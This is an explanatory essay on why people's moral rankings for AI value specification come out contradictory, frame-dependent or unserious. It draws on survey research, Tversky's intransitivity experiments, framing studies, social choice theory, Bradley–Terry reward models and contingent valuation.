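# Eliciting stable moral priorities from people whose answers are contradictory or unserious

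## What makes a moral ranking contradictory, unstable or unserious

Value specification means stating, in rules, scores or training data, what an AI system should treat as better or worse. Much of the input comes from ordinary people, who rank principles in surveys, rate chatbot replies or choose between two outcomes. These people often contradict themselves, answer differently when the wording changes, or don't take the question seriously. Psychologists, economists and political scientists studied these problems for decades before chatbot training began, and most of the useful terms come from their work.

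Suppose a respondent named Ruth fills in a survey about an AI assistant. She compares three priorities, two at a time: protecting privacy, preventing harm, and leaving users free to do as they like. She ranks privacy above preventing harm, preventing harm above user freedom, and user freedom above privacy, so her ranking is circular. For the first pair, the survey asks whether the assistant should keep conversations private even if it then fails to prevent some harm, and she says yes. A later page describes the same policy as letting some people come to harm so that conversations stay private, and she says no. Finally, the survey asks who should have the last word on the assistant's rules, and she types "my dog".

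### Five things that look alike in the data

Ruth's circle breaks transitivity, the requirement that whoever ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Nobody can write her answers as a ranked list, because she has placed another priority above each one. If she was careless, showing her all three priorities at once may resolve the circle. If she still gives circular answers, she may really compare the priorities that way, which is a harder problem for the specifier.

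Her two answers about privacy and harm show a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are worded or presented. Keeping the first answer because it came first would be arbitrary. It is more sensible to ask again in several wordings and see whether she gives the same answer to most of them.

Suppose Ruth takes the same survey again three months later and this time ranks preventing harm above privacy. Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently on another occasion, and a single switch is little evidence of why it happened. She may have changed her mind for a reason she can give, in which case the new answer should replace the old one. She may also never have had a view. An answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question is a non-attitude, and people readily give such answers out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.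 A non-attitude gives the specifier no information about a person's priorities, so it should be discarded or, better, recorded as "don't know", an option the survey should have offered.

Ruth's answer, "my dog", is an expressive answer, meaning one that a respondent chooses for amusement or for what it says about her, rather than to report what she believes or wants done. It is useless as an instruction, but she may still mean something by it, for instance that she trusts none of the serious candidates on the list. Asking again may not reveal that the answer is expressive, because she can type "my dog" every time.

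Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, propose this kind of sorting for people's ratings of AI responses. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. For preferences formed on the spot, they would improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously. If confusion or careless reading affected the answer, they would fix the task or screen the raters. They count the remaining answers as genuine preferences, and want disagreement between people to be represented rather than averaged away. They would test answers by repeating the item later, rewording it, reversing the order, and comparing the results with answers to related items.

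Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests cannot detect when two people read the same word differently and each stick to their reading. If Ruth takes "harm" to mean physical injury and her neighbour takes it to include insult, both will pass every test, and their disagreement will look like a clash of values when it is partly a difference in definitions. Jokes and protests also have no category of their own among the scheme's four.

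### Opinions that were never there, and opinions made on the spot

The idea of the non-attitude goes back to Converse (1964), *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. The study used interviews in which the same American voters answered the same policy questions several times over four years, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

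Converse found that answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. This is better evidence than low agreement alone, which could mean that many people were changing their minds. He concluded that the pattern fitted a population of two groups, one whose opinions never changed and one that answered at random. The fit was almost perfect on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. The other questions fitted slightly less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

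Suppose a population contains only people with a fixed view and people who choose between two answers at random. If 13 in 20 people give the same answer twice, then about 6 in 20 hold a fixed view. The other 14 choose at random, and about 7 of them repeat their answer by chance.

Converse checked whether badly written questions explained the unstable answers. He picked out people who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers on that subject were much steadier, which suggests the questions worked for people who had something to say. Political scientists still argue about how much of the instability is measurement error, but Converse also found that different subjects engaged different people, which matters for value specification. Ruth may have a firm view about privacy and none about user freedom, so it makes more sense to discard answers one question at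 a time than to discard everything Ruth said.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Those considerations can be real to the person, but a different question may bring up different ones. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) draws this idea from a series of gambling experiments, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players there saw two bets, one with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and the other with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, each with some risk of loss. They split about evenly when asked to choose between the bets. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic suggests that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention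 to the odds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that preference reversal was an artefact of bad experiments, but their own experiments reproduced it. Later researchers eliminated it in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that no survey about moral priorities has.

A reversal like this can arise because the person's preferences run in a circle or because two methods of asking produce different orders. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment to tell these apart, and found that 10% of the reversals were circular and the other 90% came from the change of method. The experiment used gambles, so the proportions may not hold for moral priorities. Still, anyone who finds a contradiction in survey data should first check whether the conflicting answers came from the same kind of question.

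### Why a circle counts as a fault

Some circular rankings will survive that check. The best-known objection to them is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Preferences*, 2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to trade a stamp for one she prefers.

1. She enters a shop with stamp A. The dealer offers her C in exchange for A and 10 cents, and she accepts, because she prefers C to A.
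2. The dealer offers B in exchange for C and 10 cents. She prefers B to C and accepts.
3. The dealer offers A in exchange for B and 10 cents. She accepts again.
4. She now holds the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops the dealer from starting over.

The argument assumes that money can be combined with the stamps and that the collector would always pay some sum, however small, for a swap she prefers. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, grants that foresight defeats the standard version, since a collector who knows the whole plan will stop after the first trade and keep C. He then rearranges the offers so that she pays even with foresight. She holds A and knows that up to three offers are coming, each made only if she refuses the one before. The first is to pay a little and keep A for good, the second is to swap A for B, and the third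 is to swap A for C. She knows she would accept the third offer, so at the second she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is therefore choosing between B and A at a small cost, and she pays. Refusing all three offers would have left her with A for nothing, but she prefers C to A, so she would not refuse the third.

Baumann (2022), however, argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality demands transitivity only in some cases. Some circular preferences also seem reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green one, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one, and in each pairing the other two colours seem equally good to her. Ruth may similarly be using a different consideration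 to decide each pair. The ornament example does depend on loose ties, since the person choosing finds the red ball in box 1 better than the one in box 2, yet both seem as good to her as the one in box 3.

A more practical limit for value specification is that the money pump, even if it works, shows that Ruth must give up one of her three circular choices but not which one. If she drops any one of them, the other two form a consistent ranking, and the top priority depends on which one she drops.

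### Circles among consistent people

Majorities in a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if each person's own ranking is consistent. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. It occurs, for example, if one neighbour ranks privacy first, then harm prevention, then freedom; a second ranks harm prevention, freedom, privacy; and a third ranks freedom, privacy, harm prevention. Their pooled percentages resemble Ruth's answers, but none of the neighbours is confused, and asking them again more carefully would produce the same cycle. The specifier has to preserve their disagreement because it is real.

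Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's rankings into one collective decision. Its most famous result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule can meet five particular conditions when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists these conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people hold. It must always return a ranking, which may include ties but never a circle. If everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. No one person's strict preferences may always prevail regardless of what others want. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of C.

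*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual lesson from the theorem is to relax the last condition and let opinions about C affect the order of A and B. The problem can also be avoided when people's rankings are less varied than the first condition allows. For example, majority voting produces no cycle if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on one shared line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite.

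### How comparisons become scores

Chatbot developers mostly skip the ranking and go straight to numbers. A reward model is a program trained on human comparisons to give each AI response a single score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

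P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 times in 100.

In RLHF, people first compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer in each pair. Developers then adjust the reward model until its scores, put through the formula, make people's choices as probable as possible. Finally, they train the chatbot to write responses that earn high scores.

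Numerical scores cannot represent choices that run in a circle. If the model has only Ruth's three choices to fit, the best fit gives all three priorities the same score. A large set of coin-flip answers also produces nearly equal scores, and so do the pooled choices of the three neighbours, even though each neighbour holds a firm and consistent view. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which of these produced them. Lambert goes further in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, arguing that essentially none of the conditions that would justify a single score hold in practice, because preferences drift, depend on framing, sometimes run in circles and have many dimensions.

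### Three remedies

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by revising their particular judgments and general principles until the two agree. To help Ruth reach this state, someone would show her that her ranking is circular, ask for the principle behind each choice, and let her change whichever choice or principle she was least willing to defend.

Using social choice as a remedy means taking the answers people have given and looking for a defensible rule to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues want social choice to also guide earlier decisions, such as whom to ask and whether to collect rankings, ratings or approvals.

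A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the issue in moderated groups. Ruth would first answer as she did above, then hear the case for each priority, debate with people who rank the priorities differently, and answer the same questions again.

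## Tversky's experiments on circular and frame-dependent choices

A single circular answer like Ruth's is weak evidence of a circular preference, since she may simply have misread one of the questions. The psychologist Amos Tversky wanted to find circular preferences that people would show repeatedly, and in 1969 he published a set of gambles designed to produce them. In 1981 he and Daniel Kahneman published a result on framing. Most people in their study chose one health programme when they read about lives saved, and most chose the other when they read about deaths. Researchers still argue over both findings. The argument about the gambles is mainly statistical, and the argument about the health programmes is over whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

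### Five gambles and a rule that ignores small differences

Tversky (1969) used five gambles in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Each paid a prize if a spinner stopped on the black part of a disc, and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
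| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the size of the black sector, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore the 1/24 difference between neighbours and go for the bigger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the difference between A and E is 4/24, which is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A, making their choices circular.

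Psychologists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who follows it chooses by the most important consideration if the options differ on it by more than some threshold, and otherwise moves on to the next. This can be sensible. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise, so she treats scores within three points as equal and hires whoever has more experience. Three applicants have scores of 115, 117 and 119, with seven, three and no years of experience. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but she prefers the third to the first because their scores differ by four points.

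Tversky thought people also did this outside the laboratory. He described a car buyer who starts with the basic model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each adds little to the price. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car, looks at the total, and realises he would rather have the basic model.

Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short version of the task to find people who chose this way. He kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but chose E over A. These eight attended one session a week for five weeks and chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. At each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

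The first participant chose A over B 15 times out of 20, B over C 17 times, C over D 16 times and D over E 17 times, but he also chose E over A 17 times. The majority choices of six of the eight participants formed a circle like this, always in the predicted direction. In an interview afterwards, one participant described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had formulated it. He said he didn't think so when asked whether it might make his preferences circular.

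Because Tversky screened the participants, six in eight is not a rate for people in general. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky tried three sets on 36 other students. Thirteen met his screening criterion with the gambles in the table, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps between prizes smaller. A survey designer can therefore make circular choices more or less common by changing the spacing of the options.

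### Counting up the advantages

A different rule can produce circular choices even when no difference is small enough to ignore. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. He reported the study in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954), and Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the candidates in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

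| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

Candidate A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. A student who always picks the candidate with more advantages will therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Seventeen students gave circular answers, all in this direction. The other 45 gave consistent rankings, and 21 of those ranked the candidates by intelligence alone.

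If all 62 students had flipped a coin for each pair, about 15 or 16 of them would have produced a circle, close to the 17 who did. But those circles would have run in both directions, and the odds against 17 chance circles all running the same way are about 65,000 to 1. May's result therefore depends on the direction of the circles, which a count of inconsistent respondents would miss. The marriage choices were hypothetical, and Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that the study was informal.

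Requiring a bigger win than two criteria out of three doesn't always prevent circular choices. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who compares options on a dozen equally important criteria and picks one over another only if it wins on at least 11. With 12 options, even this rule can lead to a circle.

### How a changing ranking can look circular

People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if they chose A more than half the time. He then tested whether their choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

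In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a person can fail this test without ever holding a circular ranking. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places, an alumni centre (A), a business library (B) and a coffee shop (C). She always picks whichever is nearer to where she has just taught.

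- On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and her ranking is A, B, C.
- On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and her ranking is B, C, A.
- On Fridays she teaches near the coffee shop, and her ranking is C, A, B.

Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she ranks the places by distance each day and a ranking by distance cannot be circular. Her rankings on the three days are like those of the three neighbours in a Condorcet cycle, except that they all belong to one person.

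Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Here P is the share of occasions on which the person makes that choice. Suppose someone picks A over B on 90% of occasions and B over C on 90%. She ranks A below B on 10% of occasions and B below C on 10%, so on at least 80% she ranks A above B and B above C. If her ranking is consistent each time, she must also rank A above C on those occasions. If she picks A over C on only 70% of occasions, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and no mixture of consistent rankings could have produced her choices. She would still pass Tversky's test, because all three figures are above one half. For the adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes the triangle inequality.

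Tversky's third participant clearly violated the inequality. He chose D over E all 20 times, so whenever he ranked A above D, he should also have ranked A above E. But he chose A over D 12 times and A over E only five times, so the sum is 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, which is above the limit of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight participants violated the inequality somewhere, but only the third participant's violations were clearly too large to be due to chance.

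They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles: Tversky's at 2007 prices, one with equal average payouts, and one with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student faced every pair 20 times. One student significantly violated the inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did in the non-cash set. Two violations in 54 sets of answers is about what chance would produce.

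If Ruth answers each pair of moral priorities once, on different pages, and her choices form a circle, she may have switched from one consistent ranking to another partway through. Asking her about each pair several times would help show whether she did, though few surveys have room for that.

### What later tests found

The number of Tversky's eight participants who significantly failed his test depends on the statistical method. Tversky counted five, but in 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected an error in his method and found only one. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods give three. It also describes a Bayesian analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, which compares how well the choices fit a model that allows circular preferences and one that rules them out. That analysis found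 strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight participants, and against the triangle inequality for three. In four later versions of the experiment, similar analyses found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for about a quarter of the people tested. One of those four studies screened its participants as Tversky had, so the share among ordinary people may be lower.

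It is less clear whether these people really ignore small differences. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests and found few individuals whose choices fitted any version of the rule. Ranyard and colleagues got a compatible result by fitting a model in which people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize, without ignoring either. For five of the six participants with circular majorities, this model did significantly better than one with a threshold.

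Timing people's choices is another way to separate noise from real circular preferences. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, start from the well-established finding that people take longer and make more mistakes when two options are nearly equally good, so mistakes should tend to be slow. They count someone as really preferring A to B only if A is ahead among the fast choices whatever cut-off defines "fast". Two participants in one of their data sets had similar circular majorities, at 55%, 80% and 60% for one and 65%, 90% and 60% for the other. Only the second passed the timing test on all three pairs and so counts as having a circular preference.

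The method often cannot determine which option a person prefers in every pair of a possible circle. Where it could, the typical participant's preferences were circular about 20% of the time in one data set and 9% in the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of consistent preferences plus noise can explain these cases. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people take longer over harder choices, and both data sets came from experiments designed to look for circular preferences.

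Circular choices may be easier to produce with other gambles. For example, suppose three gambles each have three equally likely prizes. The first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average, but the first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who picks the gamble more likely to pay more will choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built 11 sets of gambles on this principle, gave them to 100 people, and found cases that failed two tests of transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that both tests can mislead, for example when participants have different true preferences.

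These studies suggest that a minority of people make circular choices, and that experimenters find them mostly by designing the options to produce such choices. A specifier who finds a circle in ordinary survey data should first suspect that the respondent made a mistake or changed their ranking.

### Circles in moral judgments

Some philosophers have argued that moral value itself can be circular. In the 1990s Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed spectrum arguments. A typical one compares a year of torture with very slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times as long. Most people think the longer pain is worse, and they judge the same way each time the pain is made slightly milder and a hundred times longer again. After enough steps the pain has faded to a mild headache that lasts for an unimaginably long time. If "worse than" is transitive, these judgments imply that the headache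 is worse than the year of torture, yet many people are sure that the torture is worse.

One can accept that the headache is worse, reject one of the steps, or deny that "better than" and "worse than" are transitive. Rachels denied transitivity, and Temkin argued that this option deserves to be taken seriously. On this view, different considerations matter in different comparisons. When two pains are almost equally intense, their length decides which is worse, but when one is agony and the other a nuisance, length stops mattering. Rachels's view goes further than Baumann's claim that a person may rationally have circular preferences. If Rachels is right, in some cases even a perfectly informed and careful person could not give a specifier a correct ranked list, because none exists.

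In the best-known reply, John Broome argues that transitivity is part of what comparatives mean, so "better than" must be transitive just as "taller than" is. Like the money pump, this reply implies that one of the judgments is mistaken but doesn't identify which.

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve suggest that the mistake arises because people compare neighbouring pains by similarity. The two intensities seem about the same, so people ignore them and decide by duration, which differs greatly. Tversky built his gambles around nearly the same rule. He defended such rules as good approximations when choices are not arranged to exploit them, but the choices in a spectrum argument are. This explanation makes it reasonable to trust the judgment about torture and headaches more than the judgments about neighbouring steps. It does not refute Rachels, because someone can still insist that each step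 is correct on reflection, and the evidence that people use such rules is mixed even for gambles.

Most experiments on circular choice use money. Tversky's second experiment came somewhat closer to a moral question, because it asked students whom a college should admit. Each applicant had scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. The instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen of 36 students passed a screening like the one in the first experiment. Tversky then gave them applicants whose scores were spaced to suit the threshold each student seemed to use. About 31% of the possible circles appeared in their choices, compared with about 20% expected from people with consistent preferences whose choices sometimes vary. None of the students had noticed the circles. When one saw his record, he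 said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but then agreed that the rule was a reasonable way to choose. The students saw each pair only three times, too few for the newer statistical tests.

A more recent study, *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), asked people to choose between ways of dividing a budget among three uses. Each person answered three groups of questions, which presented rescaled versions of the same alternatives. Of the 76 participants, 69 made no circular choices within any group, but only 26 kept the same order in all three. If answers to moral surveys follow the same pattern, specifiers should worry less about circular rankings than about how much an answer depends on the version of the question.

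### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 read these descriptions:

- Under programme A, 200 people will be saved.
- Under programme B, there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

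A second group of 155 read the same story with different descriptions:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will die.

If 200 out of 600 people are saved, then 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. In the first group, 72% chose the certain outcome, but in the second only 22% did. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the difference to the starting point each wording suggests. People tend to take the sure option when they think of lives saved as gains, and to gamble when they think of deaths as losses.

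Each student saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would have chosen the certain outcome under both wordings. Since 72% chose it under the first, at least half of all the students would have chosen the certain outcome when reading about lives saved and the gamble when reading about deaths.

A specifier who wanted to know how people feel about risking lives could get either answer from this survey, depending on the wording. Framing is also unusually likely to matter here. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so there is no reason to prefer either on that basis, and a small influence can decide the choice. The result does not imply that a change of wording would lead half of people to choose a programme that saved far fewer lives.

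### Wording and order in other moral questions

Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill looked for similar effects in trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions* (1996), they gave students the same dilemmas but varied how they described the possible actions. Some students read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person, and others that it would result in the five being saved. Students agreed more with an action when the wording mentioned the people it saved. Wording explained about a quarter of the variation in answers to the question it affected most, and nearly a tenth on average.

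Petrinovich and O'Neill also changed the order of the dilemmas. In one series, students approved more strongly of intervening in a case when it came first than when it came last. Later studies found order effects among professional philosophers too.

Kelsey McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments* (2021), pooled 146 experiments of this kind with almost 50,000 participants. In experiments where different people saw the positive and negative wordings, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the more favourable wording would give the more favourable judgment about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if wording had no effect. After a correction for journals' preference for studies that find an effect, the difference fell to 0.22 standard deviations, or about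 56 times in 100.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016), Joanna Demaree-Cotton asked how many judgments would change with the wording, which is a more useful question for value specification. She estimated from earlier experiments that about 80% would have stayed the same, compared with at most half in the disease problem. The true share of unstable judgments could be higher than 20%, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out when researchers compare group totals. Still, a specifier could reasonably trust a moral verdict that 90% of respondents support under one wording. If only 55% support it, another wording could easily produce a majority against it.

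### Whether the two wordings mean the same thing

All of this assumes that the two versions of a question describe the same facts. David Mandel challenged that assumption in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). In ordinary speech, a number often means "at least" that number. Someone who says she has $20 for the taxi may have $25. If "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be saved, then programme A may save more people than programme B does on average. If "400 people will die" means that at least 400 will die, programme C may be worse than D. Choosing A in one version and D in the other would then be consistent. Mandel found that most people read the numbers as "at least", and that the framing effect disappeared when he added the word "exactly".

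Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin tested the objection more directly in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016). They explained to participants that if 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, gave examples, and quizzed them to check that they understood. People who read the numbers this way still showed a strong framing effect, so Mandel's explanation may account for part of the original result but cannot account for all of it.

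A subtler version of the objection is that a speaker's choice between two accurate descriptions can itself be informative, as Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie point out. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was once full. Similarly, a respondent might take a question about how many people a policy will save as a hint that the specifier favours the policy. Following the hint would not be irrational, but the answer would partly reflect what the respondent thinks the specifier wants to hear.

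Both objections concern whether respondents are irrational, but a specifier can act on them without settling that question. She can write "exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 will die", which removes the ambiguity and shows everyone both outcomes. She still has to mention either the saved or the dead first, so it would be sensible to give each order to half the respondents and check whether the two groups' answers differ.

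## Survey answers given as statements, protests or jokes

Clearer wording helps only if respondents are trying to answer the question. Ruth understood the question when she typed "my dog". Economists and philosophers who study elections say people give answers like hers because they lose almost nothing by doing so.

### What a sincere answer is worth

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this explanation to account for how people vote. Hudelson (1987), in *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting*, quotes their view that voting resembles speech and gives people an outlet for their moral sentiments. Unlike a shopper, who gets the coat she chooses, a voter almost always gets the same government however she votes.

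A person has reason to answer expressively when E is greater than p × B, where E is the satisfaction she gets from saying something other than her sincere answer, p is the chance that her answer changes the outcome, and B is what the better outcome is worth to her. Suppose Ruth has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding who controls the assistant's rules, and the right decision is worth $1,000 to her. A sincere answer is worth $1,000 / 10,000, or ten cents. If the joke about her dog gives her more than ten cents' worth of amusement, she will make it. On a panel of ten people, where her chance of deciding might be 1 in 10, making the same joke would mean giving up a sincere answer worth $100.

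B can also include benefits to other people. If Ruth cares about 100,000 other users and values the benefit to each at $1, B rises to $101,000 and a sincere answer is worth about $10. Brennan and Lomasky looked for evidence in turnout. The chance of casting the deciding vote in a presidential election grows billions of times as the race tightens, so people who vote to affect the result should turn out in much greater numbers for close races. Clark and Lee (2018), in *The Brennan–Lomasky Test of Expressive Voting*, doubt that this test means much, because the chance can still be tiny after growing that much.

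An answer can be true even when little depends on it. Hamlin and Jennings (2009), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, point out that the answer someone would give to express herself may also be the one she would give to get the best outcome. What she expresses may be a moral conviction. Self-interest also matters less when an answer is unlikely to change anything, so people are freer to be either generous or spiteful. The economics blogger DBx (2019), in *Quotation of the Day…*, quotes a passage in which Brennan and Lomasky expect both extremes.

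Hamlin and Jennings also mention judges, whose rulings matter a great deal to other people but hardly affect the judges themselves. People paid to compare chatbot replies are in a similar position. A rater may have real influence over a model she will never use, so p is large but B is close to zero for her unless she cares about the users.

### Paying to save birds

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Exxon expected the government to measure the damage by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in a market. Exxon hired researchers to test the method, and they reported the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992).

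In one survey, 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil. They were asked for the most their household would agree to pay every year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. Each shopper read one of three versions of the survey.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the local flyway's birds, as described | Mean offer | Median offer |
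|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds to be saved was a hundred times larger, the mean offer was only 10% higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Economists call this scope insensitivity. Taken literally, the answers imply a value of 4 cents per bird in the first version and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last.

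Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that the sums express attitudes rather than prices. On their account, the respondent pictures one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the dollar figure expresses how strongly she feels about that picture. The number of birds hardly affects the picture, so it hardly affects the sum. Her distress about the bird may still be entirely sincere.

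In one study, separate groups judged 37 public issues, either by saying how much they would pay or by using one of three rating scales. Payments and ratings ranked the issues very similarly, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. But the dollar amounts varied so much between people that differences between the issues explained only 4% of the variation. When the researchers replaced each person's amounts with that person's ranking of the issues, the figure rose to 23%. This suggests that a specifier can learn something from the order of such answers even if the amounts are close to meaningless.

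How people rank two wrongs can depend on whether they judge them together. Kahneman and two colleagues asked potential jurors to set punitive damages for a business fraud and for a faulty safety cap that led to a child's serious injury. Those who saw only one case gave a median of $5 million for the fraud and $2 million for the injury. Of those who saw both, 75% awarded more for the injury, and the medians were $0.5 million for the fraud and $2.5 million for the injury. A survey of moral priorities should therefore show competing priorities side by side, because people who judge them separately may not think to compare them.

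Researchers who use contingent valuation reply that the bird survey was a poor test. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, notes that respondents also read the percentages in the table, which were all small. Someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably treat the three versions alike, and Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have done so. When Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a mall with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, people offered significantly more to prevent the larger loss. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, collected more than 30 comparisons between separate groups, and most showed that people would pay more for a larger amount of the good. But he concedes that the original bird study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity.

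In one of the best-known successes, a survey about pesticide damage near Los Angeles, people said they would pay almost twice as much for a larger programme. Kahneman and colleagues object that the smaller programme protected two obscure fish and the larger one added bald eagles and peregrine falcons, so people may have offered more because the birds were famous. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since Exxon paid for the bird study and Carson worked on the government's estimate of the damage from the Exxon Valdez spill.

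More recent results are also mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, got an ambiguous result when they asked about Arctic oil spills of four sizes. Chung (2025), in *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, found that people offered more for conserving more of the Amazon after watching a high-quality video, which worked as well as virtual reality. People can respond to quantity, but a specifier shouldn't assume that including a number in the question means they did.

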